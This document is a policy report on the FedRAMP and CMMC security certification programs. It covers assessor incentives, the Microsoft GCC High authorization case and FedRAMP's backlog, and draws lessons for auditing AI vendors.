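# Lessons from the FedRAMP and CMMC certification programs for auditing AI vendors

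## How certification became a condition of selling to the US government

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) are US government programs for checking the computer security of companies that want to sell to the government. FedRAMP dates from 2011 and covers cloud services, meaning software and computing power that customers use over a network instead of running on their own premises. CMMC, which the Department of Defense announced in 2019, covers contractors that keep sensitive military information on their own computers. (The department has called itself the Department of War since late 2025; this report uses "the Pentagon" for both names.) In both programs, a private firm called an assessor does, or was meant to do, much of the checking, and the company being checked usually pays the assessor.

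A company that fails a FedRAMP or CMMC check can still sell to everyone except the government. Procurement-based assurance works this way, with the government requiring proof of good practice only as a condition of its own purchases. A government could check its AI vendors in the same way, and FedRAMP and CMMC are two long trials of the method whose problems are well documented.

### FedRAMP: one review, many agencies

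In *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy* (2011), Vivek Kundra, then the federal government's chief information officer, announced the "Cloud First" policy. It required agencies to evaluate safe, secure cloud options before making any new investment in information technology. Kundra estimated that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in technology spending could move to the cloud. But each agency head is responsible for the security of the agency's own systems, so a provider with ten agency customers could face ten reviews of the same service. This duplication was an obstacle to moving, so Kundra proposed to "approve once and use often".

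Ten months later, Kundra's successor turned the slogan into an order. *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (VanRoekel, 2011) set up a standard list of security requirements, a system for accrediting outside assessors and a shared store of review documents. It also required agencies to write FedRAMP's requirements into their contracts with cloud providers, which made certification a condition of sale. A strategy called "Cloud Smart" has since replaced Cloud First, and the White House replaced VanRoekel's memo in July 2024, but the program's purpose is still the reuse of security reviews.

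According to the Office of Management and Budget's *The FedRAMP Authorization Process*, an agency must now legally presume that the security assessment in a FedRAMP file is adequate for its own use at the same or a lower level of sensitivity. The agency can reject the file only if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security or finds the file substantially deficient. If it then does the extra work itself, it must record why.

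Harrow, a hypothetical company of 60 people, sells an AI tool for searching and summarizing case files, and a federal benefits agency wants it. On the route FedRAMP calls agency authorization, Harrow can begin with an optional readiness assessment. It hires an assessor to report on whether the service could meet the requirements, and FedRAMP's staff review the report. If the assessor is too optimistic at this stage, Harrow bears most of the loss, because the service holds no government data yet. Harrow must also get the agency to act as its partner, or sponsor. Once the agency confirms, FedRAMP lists the service as "In Process" on its public website, the Marketplace.

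The full assessment comes next. According to FedRAMP's *Authorization*, a step-by-step account of this route, the assessor tests Harrow's security controls, validates its vulnerability scans and tries to break in. The assessor then writes a report that includes a recommendation, and Harrow draws up a plan to fix any remaining weaknesses. Harrow also pays for all of it. In a guide for agencies, FedRAMP listed this as an advantage of sponsoring a provider, along with the fact that the provider prepares the documents and the agency only has to review them.

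The agency's staff read the file, question Harrow and the assessor, and can send the assessor back to test something it missed. A senior agency official then decides whether to sign an "authorization to operate", which formally makes that official responsible for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. So if the assessor and the official both miss a security flaw, the agency and the people whose case files leak bear the loss.

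FedRAMP's own program office, part of the General Services Administration, reviews the file only at this stage, taking files in the order they arrive. The reviewers check that the documents are complete and that the list of weaknesses is correct, but they rely on the file and do not repeat the assessor's tests. If FedRAMP's leadership approves, the Marketplace entry changes and Harrow's service becomes available to the whole government. FedRAMP's director decides how much risk is acceptable for a listing, though the data at stake belongs to the agencies. The Office of Management and Budget says that a listing is not an endorsement of the product.

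A second agency can now adopt Harrow's tool with far less work. It must still issue its own authorization before use, as FedRAMP (2026) restates in a preview of its current rules, but it does not pay for a new assessment and starts from the presumption that the old one is adequate. If that assessment was wrong, each agency that relied on it bears its own loss. Several officials may sign in turn after reading the same evidence from the same assessor, and their signatures then make the tool look more thoroughly checked than it was.

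FedRAMP is replacing this route, called "Rev5", with a newer one called 20x. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened 20x to providers in general and set June 11, 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that FedRAMP now calls its own approval a "certification" so that people don't confuse it with an agency's authorization to operate. The low, moderate and high impact levels have become classes B, C and D, and a new class A is for providers still working toward one of the others. "Third-party assessment organizations", or 3PAOs, are now called "independent assessors".

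FedRAMP has also changed the assessor's role when it certifies a service directly, without an agency sponsor. Assessors in these cases no longer recommend for or against approval, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation*. They verify what the provider does and explain their findings while FedRAMP's own staff make the official assessment.

### CMMC: checking what contractors had already promised

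The Pentagon had security requirements for contractors long before it had a way to check compliance. Since 2017, contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) have had to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The revision the Pentagon enforces has 110 of them. CUI is government information that is not classified but that law or policy requires its holders to protect, and it can include technical drawings and production data. For eight years, the government relied largely on contractors to report their own compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

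The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found that contractors did not always protect their networks as promised. The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. Seventeen dropped out of the sample, for instance because the contract had expired or involved no CUI. The auditors examined the other nine and found deficiencies in basic measures such as using strong passwords and multifactor authentication and fixing known vulnerabilities. They also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before awarding a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved CUI.

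The DoD Office of Inspector General's later *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) examined ten academic and research contractors, and CSIS reports that all ten violated the standard. A Pentagon rule from September 2020 already required contracting officers to verify compliance, but it did not apply to existing contracts unless an official extended them.

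The audits covered only nineteen contractors, and the nine in the 2019 audit were not a statistical sample, so they can't establish what share of the defense industry fell short. They do support the narrower conclusion that a signed contract clause, without anyone checking compliance, did not get even basic measures into place at the firms auditors visited.

The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019 to move away from a "self-attestation" model, the term used in the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023), a proposed version of the rule. Congress then required a consistent framework for the whole industry. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, puts the number of companies at about 200,000, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses. Contractors objected to the cost and complexity of the first version. The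 Pentagon announced a simpler one in November 2021 and made it final, with three levels, in October 2024.

| Level | What the contractor holds | Requirements | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information: non-public material that comes with ordinary contract work | 15 | The contractor itself | Every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The contractor itself or, if the CUI is defense-related, a private assessor | Every three years, with a yearly affirmation |
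| 3 | CUI for critical programs | The same 110, plus 24 | The Pentagon's own assessment center | Every three years, with a yearly affirmation |

The 24 extra requirements at Level 3 come from a companion list of 35, which NIST wrote to defend against patient, well-funded attackers. A company needs a final Level 2 certificate from a private assessor before it can move to Level 3.

The Pentagon planned to phase in these requirements over three years. Phase I began on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments only. Phase II was to add private assessors a year later, and Phase III was to add the Pentagon's own Level 3 reviews in November 2027. Phase IV was to apply CMMC to every covered contract from November 2028. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase II, so the discussion of private assessors below describes a design that never came into general use.

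Suppose Harrow also bids for an Army contract to make helicopter maintenance records searchable, and that it will hold those records, which are CUI, on its own network. The Army's program manager decides which level the work needs, and a contracting officer writes that level into the call for bids. If it is Level 2 by self-assessment, Harrow checks itself at its own expense, enters the result in a Pentagon database and affirms that it is true. Harrow may have a limited number of gaps if it closes them within 180 days. The contracting officer decides who gets the contract, but under the Department of Defense's final rule (2024) cannot award, extend or renew one unless the bidder has a current passing result and an affirmation. The Pentagon makes some spot checks, but the contract can be awarded without anyone outside Harrow having looked at its network.

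If Harrow's answers are wrong, the Army loses control of its records. Harrow also risks liability under the False Claims Act, which requires firms that knowingly make false claims for government money to pay up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The Act does not cover honest mistakes, so the Army would bear the loss if Harrow made one about a firewall.

For a private assessment, Harrow picks a firm authorized by The Cyber AB, a private accreditation body under contract to the Pentagon. The assessor reads Harrow's policies and technical records, interviews its employees and tests selected security measures. Harrow pays for the assessment and may be able to recover some of the money later through the price of its contracts. According to GAO, the assessor itself grants the certificate. Its judgment is enough to make Harrow eligible, whereas in FedRAMP a government official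 has to read the assessor's report and sign. If Harrow disputes the result and the two firms can't settle the matter themselves, The Cyber AB does.

Before The Cyber AB authorizes an assessment firm, the Pentagon's assessment center inspects the firm's own computer systems against the same Level 2 list. This inspection shows whether the firm can keep a client's data safe, but it doesn't test the separate skill of recognizing when a client can't protect that data itself.

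A wrong certificate also shifts some of the risk from the contractor to the government. Lyskawa (2025), in *DOD's Cybersecurity Rule May Help Fend Off FCA Claims*, reported that an outside review could help contractors protect themselves against the False Claims Act. That makes sense, since a company that hired an accredited firm and passed is harder to accuse of knowing that it didn't meet the requirements. But the Army has still lost its records, and the government now has a weaker claim against the company that lost them. At Level 3, the contractor no longer chooses its assessor. The Pentagon's center does the assessment and issues the certificate, so the Pentagon both makes the judgment and suffers most if it is wrong.

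### Four ways such a scheme fails

Four kinds of failure recur in the history of the two programs.

- Assessor capture is the state in which an assessor serves the interests of the firm it assesses rather than those of the people who rely on its report.
- A backlog forms when applications arrive faster than assessors or government reviewers can deal with them.
- Small-firm burden means that the cost of proving compliance weighs more heavily on a small company than on a large one, and can keep it out of the market.
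- Drift is a difference between the system on the certificate and what the vendor actually runs or does, whether it was there from the start or arose later.

Harrow, a 60-person company, chose and paid its assessor. It waited in FedRAMP's queue behind companies that had applied earlier, and it paid for the preparation as well as the assessment out of its revenue.

Drift can happen even though both programs have rules against it. A CMMC certificate lasts three years, and in between the government relies on the contractor's own yearly statement that it still meets the requirements. FedRAMP is stricter. It has long required continuous monitoring, which means regular evidence after approval that the system still meets the requirements, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine, providers must now file a report every quarter. They must also sort significant changes to the service into three kinds.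 Routine recurring changes need no notice. For an "adaptive" change, one without substantial new risk, the provider must tell FedRAMP and its agency customers within ten business days of finishing. For a "transformative" change, one that could alter an agency's judgment of the risk, it must give notice 30 business days before starting. The provider does the sorting, so FedRAMP depends on Harrow to recognize, and admit, that a change is transformative.

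The remedies also conflict. Checking every year instead of every three years would catch more drift, but it would lengthen the queue and raise costs for small firms.

### What an audit of an AI vendor can examine

"Auditing an AI vendor" can mean three different jobs. The first is checking data security, meaning whether outsiders or unauthorized insiders can read or alter the customer's information, or steal the model. The second is checking the model's behavior, such as how often its answers are wrong, whether users can get it to do harm, and whether it acts in ordinary use as it did under test. The third is checking the company's practices, such as whether it runs the safety tests it promised before releasing a model and keeps customers' data out of training when it has said it will.

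FedRAMP and CMMC cover only data security, if that includes keeping a service secure and available. They address company practices, such as staff training and the reporting of break-ins, only where security depends on them. The Office of Management and Budget notes that FedRAMP does not replace an agency's other duties on privacy and records management. An assessor of Harrow would ask who can log in to the case files, how Harrow encrypts them and how fast it repairs known flaws, but not whether the tool's summary of a claimant's file leaves out the medical report that decides the claim.

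## Microsoft's GCC High: a service authorized although reviewers could not assess it

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for federal agencies and defense contractors that handle sensitive data. It includes email, file storage and the meeting program Teams. FedRAMP's reviewers examined it, with interruptions, from April 2020 until late 2024 but never got the documents they said they needed to judge its security. FedRAMP authorized it anyway on December 26, 2024, largely because agencies across the government were already using it.

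In March 2026 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an account of the review. Its reporters had internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. The documents support its account of the main events and of the reason FedRAMP gave for its decision. Its account of private conversations is less certain, because much of it comes from former reviewers who spoke anonymously and whose own work was in dispute.

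### Approved at Justice, stuck at FedRAMP

The Justice Department wanted a cloud service that only US citizens would maintain. Its technology staff believed GCC High could meet that condition, though the department later learned that Microsoft used engineers in China. Microsoft had an outside assessor evaluate the service, and the department then evaluated it too. In early 2020 the department's deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, authorized GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. Her authorization also put the service on FedRAMP's Marketplace as "In Process", where other agencies could see it. FedRAMP's office, the last of three reviewers, received the file that April, after the other two had approved the service.

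FedRAMP doesn't normally repeat an assessor's tests, but GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) had given its staff a reason to look more closely. The report examined how four agencies authorized cloud services and found that none fully carried out the key steps. At three of them, including the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, security plans and assessment reports held only part of the required information. FedRAMP had approved many similarly incomplete files. According to a former reviewer, it was becoming stricter just as GCC High came up for review.

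The reviewers soon asked for data flow diagrams. FedRAMP requires providers to encrypt data in transit, so that anyone who intercepts it can't read it. A data flow diagram shows how data moves between servers and where the provider encrypts and decrypts it. Without one, a reviewer may know that a service uses strong encryption but not whether data travels unencrypted between some of the servers.

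Microsoft said that drawing such diagrams for every service in GCC High would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where on the route data was encrypted. FedRAMP then supplied a template showing the level of detail it expected. One former reviewer said that Microsoft's diagrams never reached that level and that the team "never got past Exchange".

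John Bergin, who handled the talks for Microsoft, blamed FedRAMP. He told ProPublica that there was "no standard" for drawing the diagrams, so something was always missing. Microsoft also says it provided comprehensive documentation and found other ways to share what the diagrams would have shown.

The complaint about standards is partly fair. FedRAMP (2021) issued draft guidance with an appendix on how to develop data flow diagrams in July 2021, fifteen months after the file arrived. An undated FedRAMP guide refers providers to the instructions in its security plan template for the detail required, and a FedRAMP briefing guide, also undated, has them confirm that the diagrams show the encryption status of every data flow and data store. Microsoft may have been guessing at the required detail in 2020, but it is hard to see how it still was in 2023. Members of the FedRAMP team also said that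 Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. FedRAMP has since acted on the general complaint by telling assessors, in *What's Changing in 2026*, to stop enforcing "ghost rules", meaning requirements that nobody can find in writing on its website.

Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers offered another explanation. They said Microsoft's own engineers had struggled for years to map its products, which rest on decades-old code. Microsoft rejects the reviewers' comparison to spaghetti but says it is continuously disentangling and hardening its systems. If the engineers couldn't map the products, that is worse for security than if the company was just slow to share a map, because then nobody could confirm that the encryption had no gaps.

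### What the assessors told FedRAMP in private

Coalfire was the first firm to assess GCC High, and Kratos later replaced it. Microsoft hired and paid both. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms confidentially told FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a sufficient assessment. In its official report, Kratos recommended GCC High.

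FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it privately whatever they were unwilling to tell a client or write in a report, because it recognized that they might not want to criticize the companies paying them.

Suppose Harrow's assessor can't establish how its case-search tool encrypts claimants' files. If the assessor reports this in writing, Harrow may hire someone else next year. The assessor can avoid that risk by calling FedRAMP privately, as long as Harrow doesn't find out. FedRAMP then learns of a problem it would otherwise have missed and knows what to ask about. People who worked with FedRAMP told ProPublica that the back channel did reveal problems this way.

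The benefits agency that authorizes Harrow's tool doesn't hear the call. It reads only the report, and so do later agencies that reuse the file, which must presume the assessment adequate. FedRAMP can't easily pass the warning on without exposing the assessor, so it has to get the same facts from Harrow. Harrow never receives a written finding that it could fix or dispute. Agencies depend on assessors' signed reports when they reuse each other's reviews, but by keeping the channel open, FedRAMP concedes that a report may leave out what the assessor thinks.

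If the former reviewer is right, much the same happened with GCC High. The warnings came in 2020, and FedRAMP spent the next three years asking Microsoft for the information that the assessors couldn't get.

Kratos says it "absolutely refutes" the suggestion that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It stands by its recommendation, says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required, and does not consider its talks with FedRAMP a back channel. Coalfire declined to respond. Microsoft says it knew of no private warnings and that none would have been necessary. Several people described the channel, but only one described what the two firms said in their warnings. Kratos could have lacked information in 2020 and received it later, in which case both Kratos and the reviewer might be honest.

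GSA responded that a provider paying its assessor creates no "inherent conflict of interest" if the assessor meets its ethical and contractual obligations. It said the correct process is to record a problem as a formal finding so that the provider can fix it. Assessors should do this, but GSA's response doesn't explain why FedRAMP needed to encourage confidential feedback from firms it had approved as independent. An experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, discussed below, is a more direct test than the GCC High case of how audits are affected by who pays the auditor.

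FedRAMP also placed Kratos on a corrective action plan. The former reviewer said FedRAMP thought the firm "should be pushing back" harder on Microsoft. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors extra training in response, so the evidence for the plan doesn't depend on an anonymous source.

FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Guide*, a training course for assessors, describes three levels of discipline:

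- In "consultation", for minor deficiencies such as incomplete testing, the firm has ten business days after a meeting with FedRAMP to submit an internal plan for fixing them. The plan goes into its performance record.
- "In remediation" is for repeated or more serious problems. FedRAMP puts a label beside the firm's name on the Marketplace, suspends review of the file in question and accepts no new work from the firm, for any client, until FedRAMP's director approves a formal plan.
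- "Revoked" means the firm loses its recognition and must spend a year requalifying before it can apply again. A second revocation is permanent.

ProPublica does not say which level Kratos reached. The middle level is a serious threat to an assessor because it can delay all of the firm's clients at once. FedRAMP may hesitate to use it because the delay also affects providers who did nothing wrong and agencies waiting for their services.

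The course also lists "conditional" recommendations among the deficiencies that can put a firm in remediation. An assessor can report individual problems as findings, but its overall recommendation has to be clear. This rule prevents vague reports that protect the assessor whatever happens. It also means that a firm that can see most of a system, but not all of it, must either endorse its client or refuse to. The course was written after Congress put FedRAMP into law in late 2022, so Kratos may have worked under different rules in 2020.

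Weak assessments extended well beyond one firm. In a proposal to revise its requirements for assessors, FedRAMP described a persistent problem with assessment reports that had poor documentation and inaccurate or incomplete testing, which forced providers to resubmit their files. It based its proposed training topics, including data flow diagrams and encryption, on common faults in those reports. But FedRAMP treats the problem as a lack of skill. Its proposal would add a practical exam for penetration testers, drop the certification requirement for junior assessors and cut yearly training from 32 hours to 24. If Coalfire and Kratos did say what the reviewer remembers, they already knew about the gap, and training would not have made them put it in writing.

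The current rules address the problem more directly. FedRAMP now tells assessors to "report disagreements plainly" and to state in their summaries where a provider's claims lacked support or remained in dispute. A warning like the private one of 2020 would now go in the official file, where agencies can read it. When FedRAMP certifies a service directly, the assessor has to explain its concerns with the client present, which is fair to the client and harder for the assessor. FedRAMP (2026) also bars a firm from assessing a service within two years of advising on it. The same rules forbid letting a provider's demands influence an assessment, but they don't change who pays the assessor.

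### The end of talks, and their revival

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others. FedRAMP had authorized GCC. After a call from Chris DeRusha, the White House's chief information security officer, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, believed he had support for holding Microsoft to the same standard as other providers. DeRusha confirmed Conrad's account of the call.

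That October, Conrad wrote to Microsoft that FedRAMP was ending its work on GCC High. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 "technical deep dive" sessions with the company but still lacked the data flow diagrams. Microsoft would have to start over if it wanted an authorization. The 480 hours equal twelve working weeks for one person, spread over about three years, which fits the reviewers' complaint that months passed between Microsoft's replies.

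According to the minutes, a FedRAMP reviewer explained the decision to the Justice Department by saying that the team had found a problem each time it got to see a previously closed part of the system. This was also the best argument against giving Microsoft the benefit of the doubt about the parts the team still could not see.

Microsoft turned to its customer, the Justice Department, for help. An unnamed department official told ProPublica that Bergin had urged the department to "throw around our weight". In December 2023 the parties met at GSA's headquarters. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and across from Conrad. Bergin interrupted a reviewer's presentation to argue that the assessor and the Justice Department had already examined GCC High and that FedRAMP should accept their findings. Rogers supported him and criticized FedRAMP's work, according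 to two people who were there. Rogers maintains, through Microsoft, that FedRAMP's approach was misguided and that it dismissed her department's extensive evaluations.

Bergin doesn't dispute this version of the meeting, and his argument has some merit. FedRAMP decides which firms may assess providers, so if it thinks a firm's answers are worthless, he says, it should take that up with the firm. FedRAMP had done so with Kratos, but that could not supply the missing information. Bergin was also describing how the program usually worked. The White House rejected this narrow role for FedRAMP in July 2024, in a memo requiring it to validate providers' "complex architectures and encryption schemes". Eric Mill, a GSA official who helped write the memo, is also among ProPublica's few named sources on the FedRAMP side.

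Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's permanent director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review within about a month. A new team set aside the argument over diagrams and asked Microsoft for evidence instead. The team's leader soon complained that Microsoft was stiff-arming them. The team reviewed only two services, Exchange Online and Teams. *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)*, a post by a Microsoft security architect (Wakeman, 2024), lists 18 services under the Office 365 part of the product, though some are minor components.

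The team found that those two services had "fundamental" problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time. In a written summary, it reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing the security of the system as a whole. Bergin called this "pretty damning" when a reporter read it to him. Microsoft says FedRAMP never sent it that feedback.

The same summary gives the reason for the approval: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." The team judged that authorizing the service with conditions for continued oversight was the "better value".

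### How use made refusal expensive

FedRAMP let agencies use a service while it was under review, as long as they had authorized it themselves. By spring 2024, according to Wakeman, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Treasury had joined the Justice Department in authorizing GCC High. Each new authorization made the service look safer to the next agency, although FedRAMP's doubts had not changed.

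GCC High spread among defense contractors by a different route. The Pentagon requires contractors that put CUI in a cloud service to choose one that has a FedRAMP authorization at the moderate level or above, or can prove it is equivalent. As Wakeman describes the Pentagon's equivalence test, a provider must complete all the steps that lead to an agency's authorization "minus the FedRAMP PMO's review", meaning the review by FedRAMP's program office. That was the only review GCC High was failing. Microsoft advertised GCC High as equivalent on this basis, citing Kratos's assessment, and called FedRAMP's remaining requests "administrative concerns".

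Salmon (2024) explains in another Microsoft post, *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?*, that a contractor could ask for the evidence and check it for itself, but only if it was already a customer and signed a nondisclosure agreement. Wakeman adds that many of the private firms preparing to do CMMC assessments had themselves passed the Pentagon's inspection using Microsoft's government cloud. If FedRAMP had refused GCC High, some of these assessors could have needed a new system too.

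Refusing to authorize a service is harder to justify once agencies have adopted it. Let *p* be the chance that the service has a serious flaw, *L* the loss to each agency if it does, and *s* the cost to each agency of doing without the service. Refusing makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than *s*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 10% and *L* is $50 million, so the expected loss is $5 million per agency. Refusing makes sense if agencies haven't adopted the service and can choose a slightly worse one for an extra $1 million, but not if they already run on it and would have to spend $10 million to move.

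| Who is affected | Cost of refusing | Expected loss from approving |
|---|---|---|
| One agency still waiting to adopt | $1 million | $5 million |
| One agency already using the service | $10 million | $5 million |
| Twenty agencies already using it | $200 million | $100 million |

The evidence about the service is the same in every row, but the right decision changes from refusal to approval once an agency uses the service. As more agencies adopt it, both totals rise and the gap between them widens, from $5 million with one agency to $100 million with twenty. A chance of a flaw above 2% would justify refusing before adoption, but afterward the chance would have to be above 20%.

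Reviewers who can't see into a system can't show that the risk is above 20%, or estimate it at all. One of them told the Justice Department that the team could not "even quantify the unknowns". In 2020, missing documents were a good reason to refuse authorization, because refusal would have caused little disruption and the burden of proof was on Microsoft. By 2024, the reviewers needed strong evidence of danger to justify the disruption that refusal would cause, so the missing documents helped Microsoft. A provider in this position benefits from delay, whether or not it intends to.

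The calculation leaves out some of the pressure to authorize GCC High. Refusal would have immediately harmed particular people who could complain. Pentagon officials called FedRAMP about the stalemate because contractors feared for their contracts. Without FedRAMP's approval to support her, Rogers would have had to answer for GCC High if hackers had broken in. A breach was only a possibility, and the people whose records it would expose were not represented at the meeting.

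FedRAMP's choice in December 2024 may still have been reasonable. A refusal would not have canceled the agencies' own authorizations, so many would probably have kept using GCC High, and FedRAMP would have had less influence over how Microsoft fixed it. The Justice Department also considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centers. FedRAMP made a more serious mistake earlier, when it let the review continue for three years without the diagrams while the number of users grew. It could have rejected the submission in 2020, when the Justice Department had only just begun moving to GCC High. A rule allowing existing customers to stay but barring new ones until the review was finished would have kept refusal from becoming more disruptive.

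Agencies had been using cloud services without FedRAMP authorization long before this. In GAO's 2019 survey, 15 of 24 large agencies admitted that they did not always use the program. One of them was using 90 unauthorized cloud services, and the other 14 were using 157 in total, according to Nextgov's *Audit* (2019). These figures show that early use was common, but not how often it later forced an approval, and GCC High is only one case. In that case, though, the link between use and approval is well supported because the reviewers recorded it themselves.

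Low prices can speed up adoption. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) recalls that after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services to the government and offered a "free" security upgrade. Dudley compares this with the 2025 agreements that let agencies buy AI tools at reduced prices. A discount makes it cheaper to start using a product but no easier to leave it, and leaving GCC High became harder while FedRAMP waited for Microsoft.

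### A warning for agencies to act on

FedRAMP attached a cover report to the GCC High file. According to people familiar with it, the report described the file's deficiencies, noted unknown risks and urged agencies to review the material carefully and take their questions to Microsoft. The FedRAMP Marketplace now lists the service as certified in Class D, the highest class, with four authorization letters from agencies.

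In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft's public reply, company vice president Lorimer (2026) calls the reporting flawed and says that GCC High passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, assessors and FedRAMP. Lorimer adds that plans with deadlines covered the remaining items, as is normal, and that Microsoft gave reviewers extensive documentation throughout. Conditional approvals are common, but Lorimer doesn't address the finding that FedRAMP's last team got through only two services, which is hard to reconcile with an "exhaustive" review. None of this proves that GCC High is insecure. The 2023 hackers broke into a cheaper related service, and undocumented encryption may still be sound.

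Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. It also hired Lisa Monaco, who left the government in January 2025. As deputy attorney general, Monaco had announced in 2021 that the Justice Department would use the False Claims Act against contractors with poor cybersecurity. Microsoft says there was "absolutely no connection" between Rogers's hiring and the GCC High decisions, that both hirings followed the rules, and that Monaco does not work on federal contracts. ProPublica presents no evidence of a bargain, and Rogers's push for approval can be explained without one, since she had signed the first authorization and her department relied on the service.

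The protection the cover report offers depends on the agencies that read it, and many lack the staff for a thorough review. GAO has warned that agencies without robust continuous monitoring may be less able to spot weak controls and may not notice an intruder promptly. FedRAMP, which has since lost much of its staff, now says its role is to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. In 18 technical sessions, Microsoft did not tell FedRAMP where GCC High decrypts email, so an agency that wants to know would have to get the answer from Microsoft.

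## How FedRAMP cleared its backlog

When the government's 2025 fiscal year began in October 2024, nearly 90 cloud services were waiting for FedRAMP's approval. The program had planned to complete 50 authorizations that year. It completed 144 and cleared the backlog, despite losing well over half its staff. Only 13 of the 144 came through 20x, the new process that GSA credited for the speed.

### Why the queue formed

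FedRAMP (2025) wrote that little more than 350 services had completed its process in 13 years, or about 27 a year. Final authorization was taking more than a year and sometimes almost two.

FedRAMP's office was small, and it read files that the sponsoring agency had already reviewed. Either could send the provider back to fix something. Agencies and providers had trouble getting timely replies, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024).

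Until 2024, providers could also apply without a sponsor to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. The board picked the services it considered most useful to the government and reviewed them in depth. It stopped work before FedRAMP had built a replacement. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that this had "created a bottleneck" and left providers in limbo after they had spent time and money on the board's process.

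Everyone else needed an agency sponsor, and agencies had good reasons to say no. Most of their estimates to GAO of the cost of sponsoring one service fell between $69,000 and $400,000, though one was $12,000 and another was $706,000. The sponsor pays this once, and other agencies can then reuse the result for much less. Suppose that ten agencies would each gain $100,000 from using Harrow's case-search tool and that sponsoring it costs $300,000. Together they would gain $1 million, but an agency that sponsored Harrow alone would lose $200,000, so each does better by waiting for another to go first. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

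FedRAMP estimated that the whole process took two to three years for a new service, if the provider could find a sponsor at all. Providers of approved services also had to wait for agency security teams to review important changes before making them. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, said in 2023 that this often took 4 to 12 months.

### What providers paid

GAO also asked 13 providers what authorization had cost them. Eight gave estimates for 2020 to 2022, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. These totaled about $12.4 million, an average of about $1.55 million per provider. For a company of Harrow's size, the average would be roughly $26,000 per employee, much of it due before the first government sale.

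The estimates cover different costs. One provider reported $367,000, which covered only its assessor. A small business reported $3 million, which also covered its own staff, outside contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Four of the eight estimates left out labor and contractors, so the low figures probably understate the full cost. Eight companies are also too few to establish a typical cost, and all of them went through the process before 20x existed.

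### From 49 authorizations to 144

FedRAMP authorized 49 services in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. In fiscal 2025, FedRAMP had authorized 114 by July, and its own timeline lists 144 for the full year. GSA estimated in August 2025 that authorization time had fallen from an average of over a year to about five weeks.

The five weeks seem to cover only the last stage. FedRAMP said it had cut "final review time" to under 30 days, and it counts its target from the day a provider submits its finished file. Harrow would still have had to find a sponsor, prepare its documents, go through the assessment and wait for the agency to sign.

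The 144 also includes a one-time gain from working through files that had piled up earlier. Once a queue is gone, a program can't approve more services than apply. New files were also arriving at a record rate. FedRAMP received 69 under the older Rev5 process in the first ten months of the fiscal year, compared with 67 in its best previous full year (FedRAMP, 2025).

Growth appears to have slowed in fiscal 2026. Adding 144 to the earlier 350 or so gives about 495 services, and MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* counted 502 in spring 2026, with another 75 in progress. A government shutdown had stopped much of the program's work for six weeks in autumn 2025. The comparison is rough because services leaving the list may have offset some new approvals.

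### What made the difference

For the full year, 131 of FedRAMP's 144 authorizations (91%) came through Rev5, although GSA's announcement credited 20x with the shorter wait. At the time of the announcement, FedRAMP had authorized only four services through 20x. It accepted its first 20x applications on May 30, 2025, months after it had started clearing the backlog. FedRAMP planned to apply some 20x rules to Rev5 services, but at the end of September 2025 it was still testing most of those rules.

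Two changes, both made around December 2024, could have cleared the Rev5 queue. FedRAMP moved nearly its entire staff onto the backlog and stopped almost all other work. The FedRAMP Board, which had replaced the Joint Authorization Board, also allowed a lighter final review, in which reviewers would check that agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk "instead of FedRAMP trying to eliminate all risk".

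The changes happened at the same time, so the yearly totals can't show the effect of each, but the staff numbers offer a clue. FedRAMP's staff peaked at 80 people in January 2025 and fell to a low of 20 that July, according to its public roadmap. FedRAMP authorized ten services that month, so even if all 20 people did nothing but reviews, they averaged half a service each. At that pace, about eight full-time reviewers could have handled the 49 authorizations of fiscal 2024.

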